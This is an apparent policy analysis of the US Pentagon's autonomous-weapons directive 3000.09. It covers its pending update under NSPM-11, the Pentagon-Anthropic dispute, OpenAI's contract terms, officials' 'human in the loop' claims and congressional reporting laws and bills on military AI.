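NSPM-11 does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "human oversight" only once, in a complaint that America's competitors pay it little regard. Its passage on accountability mainly concerns civil liberties. It forbids the agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for those obligations, which do not cover an attack on the wrong target. Section 3(a) comes closer to requiring human judgment because it calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but a weapon could meet that requirement while leaving its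 operator very little to decide.

Another provision of NSPM-11 may affect the directive indirectly. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The provision followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the AI company that refused to let the military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. When the government considers whether to approve a material update, it could also check whether the weapon now needs senior review under the directive, but NSPM-11 does not require this check.

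The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can waive this requirement for no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Waivers under the directive have no time limit, although Congress has since required notice of each one. An update to the directive could add a one-year limit in one sentence.

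Commentators disagree about the memorandum's overall direction. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says it pays "lip service" to rights and civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that it decisively shifts priority from cautious governance to speed. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change", chiefly because responsibility for how the military uses AI stays with humans in the chain of command.

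Small Wars Journal is right about the emphasis, and Horowitz's reading of the accountability language is generous, given how much of that language concerns civil liberties. But none of these readings establishes what will happen to Directive 3000.09, because the memorandum allows either an update that keeps every safeguard or one that removes the senior review.

### Has the Pentagon issued the update?

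The most likely explanation for the silence is that the Pentagon missed the deadline. It was working on the previous rewrite in 2022 and did not finish until January 2023, so 90 days was a short time for a substantial rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego had objected to the "compressed" timetable within a week of the order. The department also announced the last update in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*.

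Hegseth's Pentagon may care less about that kind of publicity, but reporters have been following the subject closely. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on the department's internal guidance for a new military command. Reporters who can obtain such a memo would have had a fair chance of hearing about a new weapons directive in the previous three months.

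The Pentagon may instead have issued the update without publishing it. In January, the Department of War (2026) approved rules that make two websites the official sources for its directives, one public and one classified. The 2023 directive is marked "Cleared for public release", but NSPM-11 does not require the new version to be cleared for release. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex by 3 September, and that annex could contain guidance on weapons.

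If officials had issued a restricted version of Directive 3000.09, the public register would probably show a new date beside it. The register includes directives that outsiders cannot open, such as one that assigns responsibility within the department for countering small drones and one listed only as "Classified Title". A copy of the register from after 3 September would therefore be strong evidence of whether the directive has changed. The law also requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, but the committees need not publish the notice.

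An update may also be on the public website and have gone unnoticed. This seems unlikely for a full rewrite, but more plausible for a minor amendment in which the department replaced its old name with the new one, adjusted a few terms and declared the president's order fulfilled.

There is no new text to compare with the 2023 provisions on human judgment, testing, senior review, exemptions or waivers. Anyone applying the policy in December 2026 should assume that the 2023 version still governs, but check the register first.

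### Are the review offices still working?

Most of the senior review depends on positions that would exist without the directive. The August copy of the register still lists charters for the three under secretaries who approve weapons. It also lists charters for the general counsel, the chief AI officer and DOT&E, whose offices supply members of the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The office of the under secretary for policy, which produced the 2023 text, is still responsible for the directive.

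It is less clear whether the working group still meets. A March 2026 Congressional Research Service primer describes it as part of the process, but the primer summarizes the directive's provisions and does not report any meetings or cases. No public evidence establishes whether the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz directed during the rewrite, still exists under that name or another. His CFR biography lists the directorship as a past post.

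The working group has no power of approval, so the senior review would remain compulsory if the group stopped meeting, but the practical loss could still be serious. Breaking Defense described the group in 2023 as a "central clearinghouse" for what had been a vague process. Without it, an armed service unsure whether a drone needs the review would have no obvious place to ask, and the service's own answer would be more likely to go unchallenged. The approving officials would also have to find other staff to assemble each case. The Pentagon could clarify whether the group is still active by publishing the dates of its meetings and the number of weapons it has considered, which would reveal little about any particular weapon.

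### The CSIS proposal to cover command software

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS wanted the update to change what counts as a weapon. They would keep the directive's test for an autonomous weapon system but apply it to "any agent", whether inside a munition or in the software that commands one. They are mainly concerned with orchestration software, their term for command software that can coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones at once. Together with the sensors and the drones, it carries out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

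Much of Bondar and Mande's evidence comes from Ukraine, where they estimate that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the strike. To coordinate this work, Ukraine relies on Delta, software that began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now takes in drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots. Bondar and Mande expect such software to take over more decisions, including whether to strike.

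They note that the United States is moving the same way. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, a formal program and, in effect, the central system in the Pentagon's plan to link its forces.

This shows that the software is important, but not that it already attacks targets by itself. In the Ukrainian example a commander still makes the decision, and the CSIS paper predicts only that such software will "soon" operate without a person in the loop. The paper is also inconsistent about drones, stating in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The difference seems to be due to Russia's V2U, which, according to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February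 2025. A new definition is therefore less urgent than the paper suggests, although it would be better to have one before the software can operate without a person in the loop.

The larger difficulty is the new definition's scope. The formal wording covers software that can select and engage targets without an operator, but the paper adds that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is far broader.

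A language model that only suggests targets to an officer, who then decides, is not an autonomous weapon under the formal wording, but the directive would cover it under the broader sentence, along with a great deal of software for maps, communications and air traffic. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department is not publicly known to use Claude, or any other frontier model, within an autonomous weapon.

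The formal wording is the better basis for an update. Senior officials cannot personally review every program that contributes to a strike, and trying would leave them less time for weapons that choose their own targets. Software that recommends targets but leaves the decision to a person still needs rules, and the current directive does little to regulate it. NOTUS overstates the gap in reporting that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI, since the 2023 text contains several requirements for AI in weapons.

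The CSIS paper is partly justified in also citing NSPM-11 to support its definition. The memorandum treats AI as a stack of technologies, from chips to applications, and requires the AI itself to be controllable. The passage the paper cites on accountability "at every level of command" is weaker support because it concerns civil liberties.

Bondar and Mande do not explain how the senior review would keep up with command software that changes constantly and might need a new review several times a year. They call for systematic evaluation after each mission, which would help officials judge whether an update had altered the software's behavior. Such evaluation would fit Gregory Allen's 2022 proposal to approve the retraining process instead of each retraining.

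The paper proposes that one organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, bring the services' drones and software together. Hegseth told Congress in April 2026 that the Pentagon would shortly announce a command for autonomous warfare, and Vincent reports that the December memo came exactly two months after he proposed one. Such a command might well build better software than the separate services have. It would also have a strong interest in fielding that software quickly, which is a good reason to leave approval with officials outside the command.

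### The CFR assessments

Horowitz asked for much less, suggesting only that the directive be made easier for the public to understand, because a document meant for officials now receives so much outside attention. He thought an update made sense given the pace of technological change, and noted that people had expected one before Trump's order. He wrote that everything else depended on the update's substance, which was unknown.

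Horowitz also told NOTUS that his office had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technologies, and that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusted the military to put reliability first. Troops do not want weapons that fail or attack their own side, but this incentive works best for failures they can see. A drone that destroys the wrong truck 50 miles away may look to its unit like one that worked. Horowitz is much less confident about the White House. He doubts that people will trust it to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and writes that human accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks.

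To deal with that problem, Nguyen proposes that Congress put the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon has issued them, so that the executive branch does not set its own limits alone. This would make the rules harder to discard but also harder to improve, and NSPM-11 calls for a review every year. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

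Congress could meet most of this objection by writing into law who must approve an autonomous weapon and what its tests must demonstrate, while leaving the definitions and technical guidance to the Pentagon. Lawmakers would not have to wait for the update, since the 2023 text already contains both requirements.

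## Do officials' assurances match the text of the directive?

Since January 2025, officials have tended to conflate the correct claim that the directive is still policy with the incorrect claims that a person approves every strike and that the department will build no fully autonomous weapons.

| Claim | How it compares with the January 2023 text |
|---|---|
| The directive is still policy | Correct until at least August 2026, and probably since |
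| A person approves every strike | Not supported. An operator must select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, but an autonomous weapon selects its own |
| The department will build no fully autonomous weapons | Not supported. The directive sets conditions for approving these weapons and does not ban them |

### The dispute with Anthropic

Several of the assurances arose from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The department wanted AI companies to make their models available for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic was willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that the most advanced AI models at the time were not reliable enough to run them.

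The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on social media that the military did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways*, 26 February 2026). His statement describes what the department wants, which can change, and the directive does not ban such weapons.

"Human involvement" also requires very little. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive calls for people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A commander who sends out a drone to hunt trucks has been involved, even if nobody sees the trucks before the drone attacks them. Parnell's assurance is consistent with the directive, but it doesn't rule out fielding that drone.

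The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CBS News what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic in writing: "we're specifically acknowledging these policies that have been in place for years". Michael claimed only that the directive was still policy, which was accurate. But the directive contains no ban, so acknowledging it would not have given Anthropic the ban it wanted.

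A person familiar with the talks told CBS News that Anthropic thought the Pentagon's added language would let either side set the restrictions aside at its discretion. The directive would have been a weak safeguard against that, since the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review and the department can rewrite the whole policy.

In another interview, Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing laws and regulations but would not let its suppliers set its rules. Much of the dispute was about who would set those rules. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. SecurityWeek reported in March that, according to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

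Human Rights Watch argued in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (3 March 2026) that the department had already abandoned its own standard, because Hegseth's January memorandum on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. This seems to be wrong. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement as current on 21 April, and the official register still listed the directive in August, with no amendment. The memorandum's emphasis on speed may still affect how officials apply the requirement.

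### What would the directive have required of Claude?

If the department had put Claude in an attack drone and let it choose which vehicles to destroy, the drone would have been an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, it would have needed senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, would have been one of the three officials deciding on the first approval.

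The drone would also have needed legal reviews and realistic testing. Relevant staff would have had to be able to audit the technology and its data sources, and tests would have had to show that developers could reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. These requirements are hard for a large language model to meet because its behavior comes mostly from training, not from rules an engineer can look up and edit. If Amodei is right about reliability, an honest review would have rejected the drone, so with the technology of early 2026, the directive might have led to the same result as Anthropic's refusal.

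The directive would not have required the department to get Anthropic's consent, follow the company's usage policy or have a person approve each attack. If the model had later passed its tests, senior officials could have approved the drone, and in an urgent case the Deputy Secretary could have waived their review. A promise to follow the directive was therefore a poor substitute for Anthropic's restriction, which would have ruled out the use in both situations.

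### Does OpenAI's contract preserve the 2023 rules?

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon and published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 by number and date, 25 January 2023. This is good evidence that the department still treated the 2023 version as its policy in early 2026, several weeks after Hegseth's memorandum.

One clause forbids using OpenAI's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive instead requires human judgment, and its 2023 rewrite deleted several references to control, so the department could argue that the directive never triggers the clause. OpenAI could reply that "human control" is loose shorthand for the directive's standard. Even on that reading, the clause would allow the system to direct any autonomous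 weapon that met the standard.

The sentence in OpenAI's contract that cites the directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous verification and validation, which means checking that it meets its specifications and does its intended job. Internal policy already required the department to do this, but skipping the checks on OpenAI's system might now also breach the contract, and OpenAI could object. To do so, it would have to find out and be willing to confront a large customer. The public would have no say.

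*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) considers whether an agreement like this can hold the government to rules it later changes. The date gives OpenAI a reasonable argument that the 2023 testing rules would still apply to its system after the Pentagon updates the directive. The argument is weaker for the clause on autonomous weapons, which refers to "Department policy" without a date and so most naturally means the policy in force at the time. If an update abolished the senior review, neither clause would clearly preserve it for weapons that use OpenAI's models.

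OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more than the citation. The company provides its models only through the cloud and says it can run classifiers, programs that screen how people use its models, to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. A model in a distant data center is poorly suited to steering a drone that may lose its radio link, but it could still choose the drone's targets before launch.

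### Trump and Hegseth

In early April 2026, President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," he said, adding that it was a decision for a president.

No president can choose the target of every missile, and the directive leaves those decisions to commanders and operators. If Trump meant the decision to go to war or to launch a nuclear weapon, his remark does not conflict with the directive but has little to do with it. If he meant every lethal strike, he described a rule that does not exist. An interview cannot amend the directive, and NSPM-11, the memorandum he signed two months later, did not add such a rule.

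Hegseth's public comments that spring were mostly about speed. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 30 April, he said that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and listed "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, complained that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions. In Good Morning America's account of the hearing, he does not rule it out.

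The directive would not have supported that commitment from Hegseth, because it allows an autonomous weapon to make the final selection of targets once senior officials have approved the weapon, or without their approval if the weapon is exempt. He could accurately have told Gillibrand that every such weapon must allow appropriate human judgment, and that an offensive one that uses lethal force needs senior review unless his deputy waives the review. That answer would have been more useful than a blanket promise or no answer.

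Gregory Allen of CSIS, who previously worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, gave the program a better summary. He said the US military has no policy against developing new offensive autonomous weapons that use AI, but that any it chooses to develop face additional technical and procedural scrutiny.

### Has a human "always been in the loop"?

The clearest mismatch is in a statement about the coming update that a Defense Department official sent to NOTUS in June 2026. The official cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions.

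This is not in the directive. The Congressional Research Service uses "in the loop" only for semi-autonomous weapons. It describes people as "on the loop" for operator-supervised weapons and "out of the loop" for other autonomous weapons. It adds that the human-judgment standard does not require a person in the loop.

The directive's senior review covers weapons that can attack without an operator choosing each target, and it exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons. If the official were right, the review would apply to almost nothing. The word "always" is also historically wrong, since the Phalanx gun, which selects its own targets in automatic mode, has defended Navy ships since 1980.

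The statement is easier to defend if "the loop" is read more broadly. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that some legal scholars use the term for an entire algorithmic decision-making process, and cites an IBM explanation that links a human in the loop to accountability. In that sense, an officer who switches on a weapon and answers for the results is in the loop. The official may have had this in mind, since the statement also places responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command. The directive supports that part of the statement by imposing duties on the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon.

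Most readers will still take the statement as a promise that someone approves each attack. The statement also says a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That claim is narrower, but it leaves the department to decide which decisions are critical.

Officials have been more candid about the directive. In February 2024, Craig Martell, then the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a government symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, according to The Washington Times (2024). He added that someone would always be accountable. The directive did not change between his remarks and the statement to NOTUS. The department could avoid the confusion by saying that a person is responsible for every use of an autonomous weapon but need not approve every target.

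### The United Nations talks

Searches found no US statement reaffirming the directive at the United Nations talks in Geneva since January 2025. The talks would be an obvious place for the United States to restate its policy, as it did in its 2018 paper on human judgment.

The negotiators' draft text of December 2025 uses a definition close to the directive's. It describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). The article takes Anthropic's objection to weapons that fire "with no human involvement" to refer to the same systems.

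That is probably what Anthropic meant, but the two phrases mean different things. A weapon can identify, select and engage its targets by itself after people have planned the mission, set the search area and launched it. Parnell's assurance depends on this difference. The Pentagon can reject weapons "without human involvement" and still build weapons that count as autonomous under both the UN draft and its own definition.

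### Are frontier models already in autonomous weapons?

The Congressional Research Service reported on 21 April 2026 that no frontier model, meaning the most advanced general-purpose AI, was publicly known to be in a US autonomous weapon. Reports from Good Morning America in May and NOTUS in June do not contradict this, because they describe models that analyze intelligence and help troops identify likely targets.

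Good Morning America reported that the Army had sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East since the start of the war with Iran. Allen explained that a cheap drone can navigate by images of the ground using computer vision, software that interprets images, so an AI-powered drone does not necessarily run on a model like Claude. A drone that uses AI only for navigation does not count as autonomous under the directive. Good Morning America's report does not establish whether any of the 10,000 drones can also select targets.

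The lack of public evidence supports only limited conclusions, because a classified program could use a frontier model without the Congressional Research Service being able to report it.

### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which guides how forces choose and attack targets, may be moving further from the official assurances. In April 2026, the department approved a new version that allows greater use of AI in designating targets. Bloomberg reported this in June from internal documents, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The department has not released the new version.

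Secondhand accounts differ on how much has changed. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that the doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, but stresses that humans initiate them under current rules. It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI might require the US military to use fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to years of study and lessons from various situations.

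*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, goes much further. It says the doctrine is already moving people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates, which they may have only seconds to veto. Sputnik's more cautious account is more plausible here, despite the outlet's obvious interest in how the US military looks, because it separates the present rule from a possible future one.

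Even the cautious version fits badly with what officials were saying, because a person who can only stop an attack that AI initiates is on the loop, not in it. The department approved the doctrine the same month Time published its interview with Trump, and about two months before an official told NOTUS that a human had always been in the loop.

The doctrine does not obviously conflict with the directive, though, because the directive already permits weapons that work this way. It also requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write doctrine for autonomous weapons "in accordance with this directive". If AI launched drones against a convoy and a commander had ten seconds to call them off, the drones and their command software would together be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. That weapon would need senior review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons that use lethal force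 cover only defense. The reviewers would also have to decide whether ten seconds was enough time for appropriate human judgment.

### Software that recommends targets

The directive may not apply if the AI only recommends the convoy as a target and an officer orders the attack. It covers weapon systems and excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that searches drone video and shows an officer a ranked list of buildings may fall under that exclusion, because it carries no munition and attacks nothing. If the officer picks a building and orders a guided missile to hit it, the missile is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Neither the program nor the missile therefore needs senior approval, even though the program may have largely determined which building the missile hit.

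The boundary is not entirely clear. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers weapons that point out potential targets to their operators, so the same ranking software would have to meet the directive's testing rules if it were built into a missile launcher. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a military dictionary, and officials might read the term broadly enough to include software closely connected to a launcher. They would have more trouble including a general intelligence program that serves many units and weapons.

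Lawmakers appear to assume that the directive does not currently cover such programs. A House proposal would direct the Pentagon to extend it to mission planning. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling the extension a "big change."

When software falls outside the directive, the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to the strike, and the department's 2020 AI ethical principles are worded to cover its AI in general. But the directive's requirements for realistic testing against an adaptive enemy, trained operators and human judgment would not automatically apply to the software.

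The military already uses such software widely. By March 2026, all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, were using Maven, the military's main system for intelligence and targeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven technology companies, including OpenAI and Google. The agreements' stated purposes were to combine data, improve awareness of the battlefield and support decisions. All of these uses could fall outside the directive as long as people choose the targets.

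The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, its term for software of this kind, by their effect on the decision to use force and their role in carrying it out. The distinction is sensible, but it does not show that the software is less dangerous. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that these systems have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that they preserve human judgment. The systems produce recommendations faster than people can check them and narrow the options before an officer sees any.

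Witnesses made a similar argument to Congress on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that had been labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. That account does not establish whether AI selected the school, but it illustrates the witnesses' concern, since an officer who approves a mislabeled target may have no way of noticing the mistake.

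## What has Congress done to hold the Pentagon to the directive?

Congress has passed three laws that make the Pentagon report on how it changes and applies Directive 3000.09. None requires the senior review itself. Several 2026 proposals would put the review into law, but none appears to have passed by early December.

All three laws are sections of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly act in which Congress sets defense policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold argue in *The NDAA* (2026) that the act is a natural place for rules on military AI because Congress passes few other major bills as reliably.

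### The three reporting laws

The Pentagon must report to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | What the committees must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 251, FY2024 NDAA | Any change to the directive | 30 days after the change | What changed and why |
| Section 1066, FY2025 NDAA | None; the report is yearly | Every year through 2029 | Approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, including weapons that received a waiver, and related legal reviews |
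| Section 1061, FY2026 NDAA | A waiver under the directive | 30 days after the waiver | The reason for the waiver, the weapon or technology it covers and how long it should last |

Section 251 applies to the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026. If the Pentagon had issued the update on the last permitted day, 3 September, it would have had to give the committees an explanation by 3 October.

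Section 1066 is the broadest of the three because it covers weapons that went through the review as well as those that skipped it. Its yearly reports will end after 2029 unless Congress extends them.

Section 1061 adds a permanent section to Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. The text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, also covers waivers under "any successor directive", so the Pentagon could not avoid the notice requirement by renumbering its policy. The notice must be unclassified, but the Secretary may attach a classified annex.

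Section 1061 also amends section 1066 so that the yearly reports must cover legal reviews. This partly makes up for the directive's waiver clause, which since 2023 has not expressly kept legal review mandatory. The amendment does not require the Pentagon to conduct the reviews, a duty which still comes from the department's own policies.

Basumallik and colleagues identify a gap in section 1061, the waiver law. The Pentagon must estimate how long a waiver will last, but the law does not clearly require it to tell the committees if the waiver runs longer. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives the review for a truck-hunting drone and expects the waiver to last six months. If troops are still using the drone under that waiver two years later, the committees might not receive a second notice, and the waiver might not appear in later yearly reports either. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring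 an update whenever a waiver outlasts its estimate, and regular updates on waivers without an end date.

### Do any of these laws require the senior review?

The Pentagon could delete the senior review from the directive without the congressional committees' permission. To comply with section 251, it would only have to explain the deletion to them within 30 days. Section 1061 would then have little effect, because there would be no senior review to waive. The yearly reports would continue, but they would have no new senior approvals to list.

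Both 30-day deadlines also run from the decision, so a drone with a waiver could be in combat for almost a month before any lawmaker heard of it. The delay is defensible in an emergency, which is what the waiver is for, but it means that the committees can object only after the decision has been made.

A more serious weakness is that the waiver notice depends on officials recognizing that a weapon needs the review. If an armed service wrongly decides that its drone is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt, it will not ask for a waiver, and the committees will receive no notice.

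The reporting laws are still useful. The Deputy Secretary must give a reason for each waiver, knowing that lawmakers who control the department's budget will read it. The committees can then hold a hearing, cut a program's funding or change the law in the next NDAA. Basumallik and colleagues see the three sections as a progression, with Congress asking first about changes to the policy, then about the weapons and then about each waiver.

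The FY2026 act also covers some software that the directive mostly does not, such as programs that recommend targets. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, including their performance and their compliance with ethical principles. The method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Maven, which all the combatant commands use, would almost certainly qualify, but a targeting program built for one small unit might not.

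Section 1535 creates a committee to plan for more advanced AI. Its report, due on 31 January 2027, must include safeguards "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", in the words of Basumallik and colleagues. Its leaders are to be the Deputy Secretary, who can waive the senior review, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in both stages of that review. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it had.

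### Has the Pentagon delivered the reports?

It is unclear whether the committees have received what these laws require. The FY2025 act became law in December 2024, so at least one yearly report should have reached the committees by now. Basumallik and colleagues do not mention any report being delivered in their July 2026 account of the requirement. They recommend watching for disclosures about waivers but do not describe any waiver notice.

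This is weak evidence that the Pentagon has failed to comply. The laws require the Pentagon to inform the committees, not the public, and even an unclassified notice can stay in a committee's files. If nobody outside Congress has seen a waiver notice, there may have been no waivers, the committees may have kept the notices to themselves, or the Pentagon may not have sent them. The committees could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the date of each report and the number of waivers, without naming any weapons.

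### Senator Gallego's letter

Individual lawmakers have also asked the Pentagon about its plans. On 12 June 2026, a week after Trump ordered the update, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead autonomous weapons to attack American or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host US forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

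Gallego is also concerned that an enemy might cause such an accident on purpose. The United States depends on other governments for bases and for permission to fly over their territory. A host government might withdraw that permission if an American drone killed civilians in its country, so an enemy who knew how to fool the drone would have a reason to trigger the attack. This is a good reason for the directive to require testing against an adversary who adapts, since a drone that works well on a quiet test range may still be easy to deceive.

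Gallego asked six questions in the letter and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, including attacks caused by software recommending the wrong target. He also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed enemy plans to exploit accidents, how it was balancing speed against the risk of manipulation, and what protected civilians in host countries. Finally, he asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory and which staff were working on civilian harm, including at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

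It is not clear whether Hegseth replied. Unlike the three reporting laws, a letter from one senator does not oblige the department to answer. The senator also did not ask whether the update would keep the senior review or whether the Deputy Secretary had waived it for any weapon, though both answers would have been useful.

### The bills of June 2026

Members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced several bills on military AI around the same time. The Arms Control Association lists proposals by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, Senator Adam Schiff, Senator Elissa Slotkin, Senator Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

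Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S. 4697) on 8 June, the same day that Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, so the two bills are easy to confuse. The Senate Armed Services Committee then used much of the Coons-Reed language in its draft of the FY2027 NDAA, along with substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The Coons-Reed bill and the committee's draft are therefore largely one proposal at two stages.

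#### The Coons-Reed bill

The Coons-Reed bill would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, under continuous and rigorous human oversight. It would require approval before a weapon enters prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The directive now allows prototyping without senior approval, so the first check would come earlier. Each approval would last three years.

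The bill would also have one senior official decide at each stage instead of three. The under secretary for research and engineering would make both decisions, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs only before fielding. This would make the review faster, and putting it into law would make it more permanent. But the review would be less independent, because the official in charge of developing new military technology would also be the main reviewer of that technology.

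The bill does not allow the senior review to be waived, but it lets the same under secretary postpone an updated legal review when a weapon is needed in a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". This nearly reverses the current rules, which allow a waiver of the senior approvals but apparently not of legal review.

The bill keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels" of human judgment and sets out two levels to define it. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. But these are levels of risk, and the bill does not specify how much more judgment a Level 2 weapon needs. The bill makes a clearer change by requiring staff to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI and to have a way to deactivate them. The directive does not require this for every weapon.

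The Secretary could still field a weapon without continuous monitoring after finding that the weapon is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, provided that no defense committee objected within 30 days. This would give a single committee a veto, which might not survive a legal challenge because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule executive decisions without passing a law.

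The bill's other exceptions are broader than the directive's. Today, a supervised gun that defends a base is exempt from the directive's senior review but must still meet its testing rules. The bill would exempt the gun from the bill's own testing rules as well, because those rules apply only to systems under its general policy, and the exceptions exclude the gun from that policy. The directive could still require the tests, but the Pentagon would be free to drop them.

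#### The Gillibrand bill

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions that resemble the directive's exemptions. The exceptions include supervised defenses of bases and crewed vehicles but not supervised defenses of uncrewed vehicles, though the directive exempts those too. At least 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon, the Secretary would have to certify to the defense committees that the weapon had passed legal review and realistic testing and that it allowed appropriate human judgment.

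The truck-hunting drone would fit none of the exceptions. The Pentagon would have to explain to Congress why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job, and it could field the drone only if Congress enacted a joint resolution naming the drone and its mission. Because both chambers would have to pass the resolution and the president would normally have to sign it, this requirement avoids the constitutional problem with a committee veto. The permission would expire after three years.

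The bill also covers software that helps choose targets for lethal attacks. The vice chairman or an official of at least under secretary rank would have to approve such software after testing and legal review. The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first using a new category of this software, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. This would close the gap that allows the use of a program that ranks buildings for attack without any senior official having approved the program.

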